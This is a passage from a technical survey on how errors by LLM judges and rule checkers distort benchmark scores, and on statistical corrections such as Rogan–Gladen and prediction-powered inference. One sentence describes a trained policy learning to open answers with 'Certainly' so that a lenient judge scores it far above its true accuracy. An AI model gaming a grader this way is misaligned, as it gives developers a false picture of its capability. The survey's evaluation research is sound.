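The survey also gives error rates for a rule-based checker and a model judge on MATH-500, the 500 competition problems used in several of the training experiments. The checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. The judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. These rates come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

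Suppose a model's true accuracy on these problems rises from 40% to 80%.

| | Reported by the rule | Reported by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of 40% | 35.8% | 53.7% |
| True accuracy of 80% | 71.7% | 73.8% |
| Apparent gain in points | 35.8 | 20.1 |

The rule's scores show most of the improvement, and the judge's show about half. The judge makes far more mistakes than the rule, but at a true accuracy of 80% its score is closer to the truth because many of its mistakes offset each other. At a true accuracy of about 85%, both would give a score of 76.4%, so a developer who compared them on one strong model could easily conclude that they were interchangeable.

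The calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same as the model improves. This is doubtful, because Huang and colleagues found that rules reject more correct answers from stronger models. The calculation also uses only one judge, and others do much better. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, GPT-5 graded responses using the answer key. On 70,431 responses with whole-number answers that a rule could also read, GPT-5 and the rule disagreed on 483. GPT-5 accepted 351 responses that the rule rejected and rejected 132 that the rule accepted, so their scores would differ by only 0.3 points. These were easy cases, as the rule could not find a final answer in another 26% of the responses.

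The difference was much larger with a smaller judge and messier answers. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a strict symbolic checker with an 8-billion-parameter judge on 400 maths responses. They disagreed on 59, and each time the judge accepted what the checker had rejected, so the judge's score would be almost 15 percentage points higher. Some of that difference came from errors in the checker's grading. In an estimated 8.7% of graded responses, it had either rejected a correct answer or used a faulty reference. The true score was probably between the two.

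That 8.7% is a share of all responses, so it can't be used directly in the formula, which needs the share of correct responses that the checker rejects. Published error rates often use a different denominator from the formula's. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% of which were correct. If a rule with that share of correct responses among its rejections accepted no wrong answers and reported a score of 50%, the true accuracy would be 50% plus 38.5% of the rejected half, or about 69%. Its false negative rate would be 28%, not 38.5%.

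### Shrinking differences

When a judge has the same error rates for two models, the false positive rate $f$ adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other:

$$R_A - R_B = J\,(a_A - a_B)$$

The reported gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also derives this result. The rule on MATH-500 has a J of 0.896 and the judge has a J of 0.502, so a true lead of 10 points becomes a reported lead of about 9 points with the rule and about 5 with the judge. As long as J is positive, the better model should still score higher.

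A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. The number of questions needed to detect a difference grows roughly with $1/J^2$, so a judge with a J of 0.5 needs about four times as many questions as an exact check that makes no errors.

Judge error distorts relative improvements more than differences in points, because $f$ doesn't cancel in a ratio. When a model's accuracy doubles from 40% to 80%, the rule's score also doubles, but the judge's score rises from 53.7% to 73.8%, a relative increase of only 37%.

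The same judge may shrink the score difference between two models by different amounts in different evaluations. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measures a judge's total error rate, the sum of its false positive and false negative rates, or $1-J$. Judges had higher total error rates when they did not see a reference answer, so the same two models would look closer together in an evaluation without one. About 6% of the 52,500 judgments in that study contained no usable verdict. The choice between counting these as acceptances, counting them as rejections and dropping them changed the total error rate by up to 0.061.

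### Reversed rankings

A judge can rank the worse of two models higher if its error rates differ between them. Suppose model A is correct 60% of the time and model B 55%, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from either. It also accepts 20% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's, perhaps because B's are longer or more confident. A then scores 62% and B 67.5%.

$$R_A = 0.60 \times 0.9 + 0.40 \times 0.2 = 62\%$$

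$$R_B = 0.55 \times 0.9 + 0.45 \times 0.4 = 67.5\%$$

Model A is 5 points better than Model B but appears 5.5 points worse. A much smaller drop in the judge's specificity for B would have been enough to reverse the ranking. With everything else unchanged, the two models tie when that specificity falls to 0.72, and B scores higher below that.

Averaging a judge's two error rates over many models would hide this problem, so *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calculates the rates separately for each pair of judge and graded model. The paper covers more than 413,000 verdicts on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Reversals also occur in practice, as Fiedler found with two models on that benchmark's biology questions.

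The biases described earlier make unequal error rates likely. A judge that favors its own family's writing will probably accept more wrong answers from that family. Exact checks can also have unequal error rates if one model writes its answers in the form the rule accepts and another doesn't.

### False trends

The same arithmetic applies to successive versions of one model, for example if true accuracy stays at 50% and the judge's sensitivity at 0.9, while its specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.6 because each version writes more plausible wrong answers.

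| | Specificity | True accuracy | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 0.8 | 50% | 55% |
| Newer version | 0.6 | 50% | 65% |

A chart of these scores would show steady progress where there was none. Keeping the same judge and prompt would not prevent this, since only the answers have changed.

Specificity can fall much further than in this example. Zhou and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, found that the specificity of a judge working without reference answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models writing the answers got stronger. With the accuracy and sensitivity in the table, that drop alone would raise the reported score from 61% to 86.5%. In practice a stronger model also gets more answers right, so part of any rise would be real, but you can't tell how much from the score alone.

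Training on the judge's verdicts can have a similar effect. The judge in the first section accepts any incorrect answer that opens with "Certainly". If a policy learns to open every answer that way, the judge will give it a score of 94% when its true accuracy is 60%.

Errors can also hide real progress. Suppose a rule never accepts a wrong answer, and accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while the rule's sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The score is 72% both times. Huang and colleagues' results for stronger models suggest a milder version of this effect. Zhou and colleagues' judge rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If a new model's gains are mostly on hard problems, such a judge will miss many of them.

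### Why more questions do not help

Benchmark scores often come with an error bar, usually a *95% confidence interval*. If someone repeated the test many times with new questions of the same kind, about 95% of such intervals should contain the quantity being estimated. For a score $R$ on $n$ questions, the usual interval is

$$R \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

The square root measures *sampling error*, the variation from which questions happened to be in the test. It shrinks as $n$ grows, but the interval is centred on the judge's score, and more questions don't move that score towards the true accuracy.

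Take the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and a model whose true accuracy is 50%. The expected score is 60%. If the score comes out at exactly that, these are the intervals:

| Questions | 95% interval | Contains the true 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.4% to 73.6% | Yes |
| 500 | 55.7% to 64.3% | No |
| 5,000 | 58.6% to 61.4% | No |

Only the smallest test's interval contains the true accuracy, and only because it is so wide. Lee and colleagues simulated this judge with 1,000 questions at 21 levels of true accuracy, repeating each test 10,000 times. At all but a few levels, intervals calculated from the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy. By the formula, those few levels must be close to the crossing point of 75%.

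Even random judging errors don't average out over a large test. A judge that accepts each incorrect answer with a probability of 20% raises the score, and wrongly rejected correct answers cancel this increase only if there are equally many of them, which happens only at the crossing point.

Asking the judge several times about each answer has the same limitation. It reduces the variation between runs, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes nearly every time. In the test with 48 wrong proofs, neither taking the majority of five verdicts nor giving GPT-5 a correct solution solved the problem of false acceptances.

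When a judge's errors reverse the ranking of two models, a larger test makes the wrong ranking more likely. In the reversal example, with 100 independent questions for each model, the better model would still score higher by luck about one time in five. With 10,000 questions each, it would almost never score higher. To remove the bias, a developer needs estimates of the judge's error rates for those models, which normally means having people grade some of the answers.

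### Win rates

Fiedler points out that the formula also applies to the many judged benchmarks that report how often one model's response beats another's. Here $a$ is the share of pairs in which people prefer model A, $s$ is how often the judge picks A when people do, and $f$ is how often it picks A when people prefer the other response.

If the judge is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, a true win rate of 50% is still reported as 50%, and every other win rate moves towards 50%. This also narrows the gaps between Elo ratings.

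A lenient judge can overrate two models, A and B, when it grades them separately, but in a direct comparison, a judge that favours A's style underrates B by exactly as much as it overrates A.

Lee and colleagues compared a judge's win rates with people's votes for six Chatbot Arena models from 2023 or earlier. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the raw win rate was biased for all six. They also found cases where raw verdicts ranked the models differently from the human votes. The comparison uses people's preferences as the standard, so even a win rate with no judge error would measure what voters liked, which may include some wrong answers.

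## Correcting a judged score with human labels

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can work backwards from the reported score to the true accuracy. Epidemiologists do the same when they estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that misses some cases and flags some healthy people. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for such tests in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges.

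### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The expected score is $R = f + Ja$, where $a$ is the true accuracy, $f$ the judge's false positive rate and $J$ its Youden's J. Solving for $a$ gives the correction:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{R - f}{J}$$

For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, $f$ is 0.3 and $J$ is 0.6. If this judge reports a score of 60%, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 50%. METR used a special case of this formula when it divided maintainers' acceptance rates by 0.68, which amounts to assuming a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1.

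In practice, a developer has to estimate the error rates from a *calibration set*, a sample of responses that both the judge and people have graded. These estimates are uncertain too, so the corrected score has a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n} + \frac{\hat{a}^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\hat{a})^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}}$$

Here $s$ is the sensitivity, $n$ is the number of responses that only the judge graded, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect responses in the calibration set. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the corrected score.

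With 1,000 judged responses and a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones, the interval for the example runs from 39.7% to 60.3%. This is much wider than the interval around the raw score, but it contains the true accuracy of 50%. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for limited samples, which change the interval to 39.4% to 60.3%. In their simulations with these sample sizes, the adjusted interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every accuracy level they tried.

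About three quarters of the variance in this example comes from the calibration set, so judging 100,000 responses instead of 1,000 would narrow the margin only from 10.3 points to 9.0.

The method assumes that the human labels are right, that J is above zero, and that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set as on the test. The last assumption could easily fail if, for example, the test responses are longer and the judge is more lenient towards long responses. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long responses to deal with this. The method's main attraction is that the two sets don't need to have the same share of correct responses.

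### When direct human grading is better

Lee and colleagues give an example with the same judge, a reported score of 30% and a very large test, in which about 200 calibration labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. This case is unusually favourable because this judge gives a score of 30% to a model that gets everything wrong. The corrected score is therefore zero, and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. At a reported score of 60%, the formula gives a width of about 18 points with 200 labels, and narrowing the interval to 10 points takes about 640 labels.

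The developer could instead ignore the judge and have people grade 200 test responses directly. For a model with 50% accuracy, this gives an interval 14 points wide, so using the judge would have made the estimate worse.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score beats direct grading with the same number of labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.854. When both are 0.9, the corrected score is better only for models whose accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough for the correction to beat direct grading, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons with human votes.

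*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* reports a similar comparison on multiple-choice questions. Eight models each judged the other seven's answers to MMLU-Pro without the answer key, giving 56 pairs of judge and graded model. Calibrating the judge took fewer human labels than direct grading in only 6 of these pairs, and in none of the 56 pairs on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. In the best case, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, direct grading needed 1.45 times as many labels as calibration. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would take four times as many labels as direct grading.

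Even these figures overstate the judge's value. They assume the calibration set has the best possible mix of correct and incorrect responses, but nobody knows which responses are correct until someone has graded them. They also leave out the cost of running the judge. With that cost included, the judge saves money only if a human label costs more than 9 cents in the best of the six cases and more than $21.55 in the worst.

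Careful sampling can reduce the error in direct grading without a judge or more labels. The same paper grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.56 points, because most of the answers were in one or two groups.

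### The Chatbot Arena test

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on the six Chatbot Arena models whose raw win rates were biased. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates and the other 90% to test the result. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

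The correction had mixed effects on rankings. This table shows how often each method put all six models in the right order.

| Judge | Votes used for calibration | Raw win rates | Corrected win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already ranked the models well, so correcting them with few calibration labels mostly added noise. Removing bias from each score may not improve the ranking if the calibration set is too small.

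### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the calibration set only to estimate the judge's error rates. It does not use the share of those responses that were correct. If the calibration responses are a random sample of the test, that share is an estimate of the model's accuracy. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this estimate.

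PPI starts with the human result on the calibration set and adjusts it by comparing the judge's scores on the two sets:

$$\hat{a} = H + \lambda\,(R - R_{\text{cal}})$$

Here $H$ is the share of calibration responses that people accept, $R_{\text{cal}}$ is the share that the judge accepts, and $R$ is the judge's score on the remaining responses. If $R$ is higher than $R_{\text{cal}}$, the remaining responses are probably a little better than the calibration responses, and the estimate goes up.

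The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the judge's scores. It is 1 in the original method and 0 if the developer uses human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, chooses the value that minimizes the variance. Fiedler shows that a multiplier of $1/J$ gives exactly the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

In an invented example, people accept 96 of 200 calibration responses. The judge accepts 87 of those 96 and 31 of the other 104, so it accepts 59% of the 200. It also accepts 60% of 10,000 further responses.

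| Method | Multiplier | Estimate | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 48.0% | ±6.9 |
| PPI | 1 | 49.0% | ±6.1 |
| PPI++ | 0.6 | 48.6% | ±5.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.64 | 49.6% | ±8.8 |

All four methods are unbiased here, apart from small-sample effects, but PPI++ is the most precise. When the judge is weak, the PPI++ multiplier shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen multiplier grows and amplifies the noise. A very small calibration set can reduce the advantage of PPI++, because the developer must also estimate the multiplier.

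The Rogan–Gladen method is better when the share of correct responses differs between the calibration set and the test. Suppose only 25% of the calibration responses are correct, perhaps because someone collected difficult cases, while the model's accuracy on the test is 50%. The judge with a J of 0.6 would score the two sets at 45% and 60%. PPI would add that 15-point difference to 25% and estimate 40%. Rogan–Gladen would first divide the difference by 0.6, making it 25 points, and so reach the correct 50%. PPI++ is the better choice when the labels come from a random sample of the test responses, and Rogan–Gladen when they come from elsewhere, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both places.

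### Reusing one model's calibration for another

A developer who releases a new model every few weeks would like to calibrate the judge once and reuse the error rates. Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge saw a model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from an answer key. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

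The shared correction in the table takes error rates measured on Qwen's answers and applies them to both models. PPI++ uses the same total number of labels but divides them between the models. The last four columns show Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Subject | Judge | J for Gemma | J for Qwen | True lead | Raw scores | Shared Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
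| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

Gemma was better than Qwen in biology, but the shared correction put it 22 to 33 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. A shared correction divides the raw gap by J, which makes the gap larger but can't fix a wrong sign. The raw gap was wrong because the judges graded the two models differently. Mistral Large, for example, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

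Measuring separate rates for each model removed the confident error but left the Rogan–Gladen estimate useless in biology. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval for Gemma's lead ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. PPI++ got the sign right but exaggerated the lead about threefold. Mistral Large judged Gemma's answers so poorly that the PPI++ multiplier must have been close to 0.1, so the estimate for Gemma was nearly the same as its accuracy on the calibration questions. Gemma probably happened to do better on those questions than on the test.

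Fiedler recommends comparing J between models before sharing a calibration, and treating a clear difference as a warning. This check would have flagged the biology results but not the maths results, where the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still produced a clear lead for Qwen in maths, when there was practically none.

Similar values of J are not enough to justify using the same correction for two models, because J depends on the sum of sensitivity and specificity, so a higher sensitivity can make up for a lower specificity. On engineering questions, Mistral Large had a sensitivity of 0.705 and a specificity of 0.637 when grading Gemma, compared with 0.650 and 0.796 when grading Qwen. The difference in J could have been due to chance, but the shared correction turned Gemma's true lead of 1.2 points into a lead of 20.8. A developer should therefore compare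 sensitivity and specificity separately, which requires labels for the new model.

These judges had the hard task of working out the answer from someone else's reasoning. A judge with a reference answer would have a higher J, which leaves less room for its error rates to differ between models.

### The factor-of-two limit

Each new model needs its own human labels, though a judge can reduce the number required. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on this reduction in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the model's answers, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels by more than half, however many responses the judge grades.

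The theorem applies when each response is scored as correct or incorrect and people label a random sample of the responses. The correction may use the human labels and the judge's verdicts, but not the content of the questions. The theorem also assumes that the judge is right at least half the time.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that no unbiased method has a lower variance than PPI++ in this setting. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, PPI++ makes each human label worth

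$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Halving the number of labels therefore requires a $\rho^2$ of 0.5.

The second step shows that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed 0.5. An example shows why for a judge with a positive J. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. A judge that accepted every answer would grade 90 correctly. Each incorrect answer that a real judge rejects adds one to that total, and each correct answer it rejects subtracts one. A judge that grades no more than 90 correctly must therefore reject at least as many correct answers as incorrect ones, so an answer it rejects is at most 50% likely to be wrong.

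Let $w$ be the share of answers that are wrong and $r$ the share that the judge rejects. The squared correlation is

$$\rho^2 = \frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{rejected}) - w}{1-w} \times \frac{P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{wrong}) - r}{1-r}$$

The first fraction is at most one half because the probability in it is at most one half. The second fraction is at most 1. In the example, the most useful judge would reject all 10 wrong answers and 10 correct ones. Its $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so 100 human labels used with this judge would give the same precision as 180 without it.

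A high rate of agreement between a judge and human labels doesn't guarantee that the developer will need fewer labels. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts a random 95% of its answers, the judge agrees with the human labels on 90.5% of the answers and the raw score is unbiased. But the verdicts carry no information about which answers are right, so the developer needs as many labels as without the judge.

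Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible savings on real data. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, $\tau$ came close to two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, $\tau$ was often well below two and exceeded it only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised $\tau$ a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it then just exceeded two for the slightly weaker Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. Earlier studies of PPI had rarely found gains of more than 50%.

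### What the limit does not rule out

The theorem does not apply when judging is much easier than answering. Dorner and colleagues extend their result to judges that make fewer mistakes than the model being graded. If the judge makes half as many, it can reduce the human labels needed by a factor of at most four instead of two, and if it makes a tenth as many, by at most twenty. A judge with a reference answer can make fewer mistakes than the model. GPT-6 Astra was right 96.7% of the time when it matched final answers to a reference. If its errors were evenly split between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, PPI++ would need about an eighth of the human labels otherwise required to measure a model with an accuracy of 60%.

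For the same reason, a strong judge can save many labels when it grades a small, cheap model, which developers often need to do. The theorem limits these savings most when developers grade a new frontier model on problems without a reference answer, where the best available judge may be no better than the model.

A developer can also get past the limit by making stronger assumptions. If the judge's error rates were the same for every model, a large calibration set for one model would work for all of them, and a new model would need no labels. But Fiedler's results show that this assumption can fail badly. A developer can also choose more cleverly which responses to label, but Dorner and colleagues found that this rarely raised the judge's contribution above a factor of two for frontier models.

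### Bounds on the error rates

The limit applies to unbiased methods, so a method that accepts a little bias can do better. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) assume only that each of the judge's error rates lies within a range. Their method keeps the error rates within those ranges and looks for the combination of true accuracy and error rates that makes all the observed verdicts and labels most likely.

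The ranges come from the human labels. If the judge accepts 2 of 20 responses that people marked as incorrect, the range for its false positive rate is about 6% to 22%. These are 75% ranges, so the true rate will sometimes fall outside them. More labels make the range narrower.

The ranges prevent a small, unrepresentative calibration set from producing implausible error rates, which lowers the variance, but a wrong range introduces bias. Shen and colleagues analysed the extreme case in which the developer fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values. The bias then stays the same however much data the developer collects, while the advantage in variance shrinks, so an unbiased method eventually becomes more accurate. Their proofs do not cover ranges estimated from the same labels that the method later reuses.

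In tests, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, equivalent to having about 10% more labels. A version that estimates separate error rates for different levels of the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% when labels were scarce, equivalent to about 40% more labels. The 30% reduction came when estimating how often Alpaca 7B, an early chatbot, wrote unsafe responses, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. Both versions still need human labels, though fewer for the same accuracy.

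### Length bias and real quality

Some corrections use no human labels. For example, since many judges favour long answers, a developer might estimate how much length raises an answer's chance of winning and subtract that amount. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that developers cannot make this estimate from comparisons alone.

In the usual model, the log-odds that a judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ are

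$$\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b)$$

where $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, and $c$ is the judge's bias towards elaborate answers. (The full model also has a term for the order of the answers, which swapping them can measure.) Now raise the quality of every elaborate answer by one unit and lower $c$ by one. Every predicted verdict stays the same. The verdicts therefore fit equally well whether elaborate answers are better or the judge only likes them more. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about $c$.

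Software that reports a length-corrected score has to fill this gap with an assumption, typically that length and quality are unrelated. Xu and colleagues first tested the correction on answers designed to meet that assumption. When five inexpensive judges picked the best 5 of 30 answers, the correction raised the share they found by 20 to 32 percentage points. It made little or no difference for most frontier judges, which already found all five.

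The correction made results worse when longer answers were better. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human quality ratings, people tended to rate longer summaries higher, and the correction lowered the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction became harmful when the correlation between elaboration and quality exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup.

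A few trusted comparisons can show whether to apply the correction. Xu and colleagues applied it only if it agreed with those comparisons at least as well as the raw verdicts did. With 10 trusted comparisons, this rule allowed no harmful corrections in 6,000 trials, but it allowed only 34% of helpful ones. With 40 comparisons, it allowed 59% of helpful ones. The trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true rate of harmful corrections could still be as high as 6%.

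The other remedy is to write a terse and an elaborate version of the same content and have the judge compare them. Because the content is the same, the verdicts measure how much the judge prefers elaboration. People would have to compare the same pairs to show whether readers like it as much. In the markdown test described earlier, people slightly preferred the formatted version, while most judges strongly preferred it. If the benchmark is meant to measure what people prefer, only the difference between people and judges counts as bias.

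### Errors in the human labels

All corrections that use human labels estimate the score people would have given. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that this standard is unreliable because human graders, too, defer to apparent authority and overlook false information. Bad labels may also explain most of GPT-6 Astra's apparent leniency towards invented facts.

Suppose human graders accept 95% of correct responses and 10% of incorrect ones. They would give a model with a true accuracy of 50% a score of 52.5%. If the calibration set is a random sample of the test, both PPI and Rogan–Gladen will reproduce that 52.5%, and more labels of the same quality will not bring the estimate closer to 50%.

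The error can be much larger when the calibration set has a different share of correct responses, which is the situation that favours Rogan–Gladen. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a calibration set in which 25% of responses are correct lowers the measured sensitivity to 0.76, because many of the responses that these graders accept are really incorrect. The measured J falls from 0.60 to 0.45. If the judge and the graders make their mistakes independently, the model's corrected score is 65%. PPI would give 46%, which is closer to the truth, but only because two of its errors partly cancel.

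A calibration set also can't reveal mistakes that people and the judge share, such as trusting invented citations. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* extends its cost comparison to imperfect graders, but its experiments use an answer key instead of people, so they do not measure how often human graders are wrong. A developer can measure this by giving the graders some responses that an exact check has already scored.

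## What judged scores can show about AI capability

Humanity's Last Exam, HealthBench and PaperBench, three well-known tests of advanced AI, publish a model judge's grades without correcting them for the judge's errors. GDPval takes its main results from human experts but also offers an automatic grader. How much a reader can rely on an uncorrected score depends on what the judge had to decide and what the reader wants to conclude.

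### Grading in four well-known benchmarks

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 very hard questions with short answers. Its judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives the question, the response and the answer key. The prompt instructs it to extract the final answer and compare it with the key, and it must not solve the problem or argue for a different answer. The judge therefore needs little knowledge of the subject, and the larger risk is a wrong key. From two audits of 200 questions each, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the public set.

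HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. GPT-4.1 judges separately whether a response meets each criterion in a physician's rubric. Physicians have graded a large set of responses on 34 general criteria, so GPT-4.1's grades can be compared with theirs. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, repeated this comparison on a sample of 3,000 gradings, and GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.707 against the physicians. In *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a method for building medical models, physicians had a macro-F1 of only 0.672 against one another.

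GPT-4.1 therefore seems to agree with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, at least on the general criteria. But the test does not cover criteria specific to a single conversation, which made up 85% of the 41,180 criteria that applied to Google's summaries.

PaperBench asks an AI agent to replicate a published AI research paper, and a judge marks the attempt against a rubric of small requirements. *PaperBench* (2025) compared several judges with human grades on attempts at five papers. The chosen judge, o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.83 and cost $66 per paper. If half the requirements were met and the judge's errors were split evenly between false passes and false fails, it would misjudge 17% of the requirements and have a Youden's J of 0.66. One agent's true lead of 10 points over another would then appear as 6.6 points.

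GDPval covers work from 44 occupations, and its tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had experts compare a model's finished files with a human professional's, without labels. Each comparison took more than an hour, so they also built an automatic grader from GPT-5. They scored every verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if it preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and defined agreement as

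$$A = 1 - |H - G|$$

averaged over comparisons, where $H$ is an expert's verdict and $G$ the automatic grader's. The automatic grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. That looks close, but a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Measured from there, the automatic grader achieved about three quarters of what a second expert would. It did worse on the work of strong OpenAI models, possibly because it favoured its own family. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human grading.

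Agreement can be much higher when the judge makes a narrower decision. *MKA* (2026), another benchmark of professional tasks, applied GDPval's measure to pass-or-fail criteria. Its judge agreed with experts 96.2% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. The criteria were evidently clear, but an expert could agree with every verdict and still reject the work for a fault that no criterion mentions.

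Some benchmarks don't measure their judge's accuracy. *Mr.LHDR* (2026) tests AI agents on long research tasks and reports a model judge's verdicts, which nobody audited or calibrated against human labels.

### The rise on Humanity's Last Exam

In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the highest score on the full set of HLE, at 8.0%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools. Judge error can account for at most a small part of this rise.

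One reason is that the early scores limit how high the judge's false positive rate could have been. The reported score is $R = f + Ja$, so it can't be lower than the false positive rate $f$ unless $J$ is negative. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, so the judge accepted at most 2.7% of GPT-4o's wrong answers. For o1 the limit is 8.0%. There is also direct evidence that judges are good at this kind of comparison. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, every judge tested agreed with people on more than 96% of 150 answers.

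The table shows the true accuracies that would produce the two published scores under different assumptions about the judge.

| Assumed judge | True accuracy, early 2025 | True accuracy, November 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 8.0% | 74.2% | 66.2 |
| Accepts 97% of correct answers and 3% of incorrect ones at both dates | 5.3% | 75.7% | 70.4 |
| Accepts 80% of correct answers and no incorrect ones in 2025, then all correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones in 2026 | 10.0% | 71.3% | 61.3 |

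If the error rates stay the same, the judged scores understate the rise. The last row assumes that the judge went from strict to lenient, the least favourable change for a claim of progress. Even then, a rise of 61 points remains. For a true accuracy of 8% to produce a score of 74.2%, the judge would have to accept 72% of incorrect answers. A judge that compares a short answer with a key is very unlikely to accept that many.

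Wrong answer keys are a bigger problem, but they mostly make scores understate ability. In *HLE-Verified*, experts corrected flawed questions and answers, which raised seven models' scores on the text questions by 7.8 to 11.5 points without changing their ranking. On the corrected questions alone, scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. The reviewers used models' answers to help find suspicious questions, so they were probably more likely to notice wrong keys that lowered scores than ones that raised them. If every disputed key in the original audit were wrong, a model that answered everything correctly would score about 85%.

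The rise may still overstate how much general ability has improved. Phan and colleagues kept most questions only if o1 and several other models failed them, which lowered those models' scores. This effect was probably modest, because o3-mini was not used in the filtering and still scored only 13.4% on the text questions. The questions have also been public since early 2025, so a later model may have seen some of the answers in training or found them with its tools. A better judge would not help with either problem, but testing models on HLE's private questions would help with the second.

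### Changing the judge

A change of a few points on an open-ended benchmark is much harder to interpret. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the MT-Bench questions, then had each model grade all the answers, including its own, from 1 to 10.

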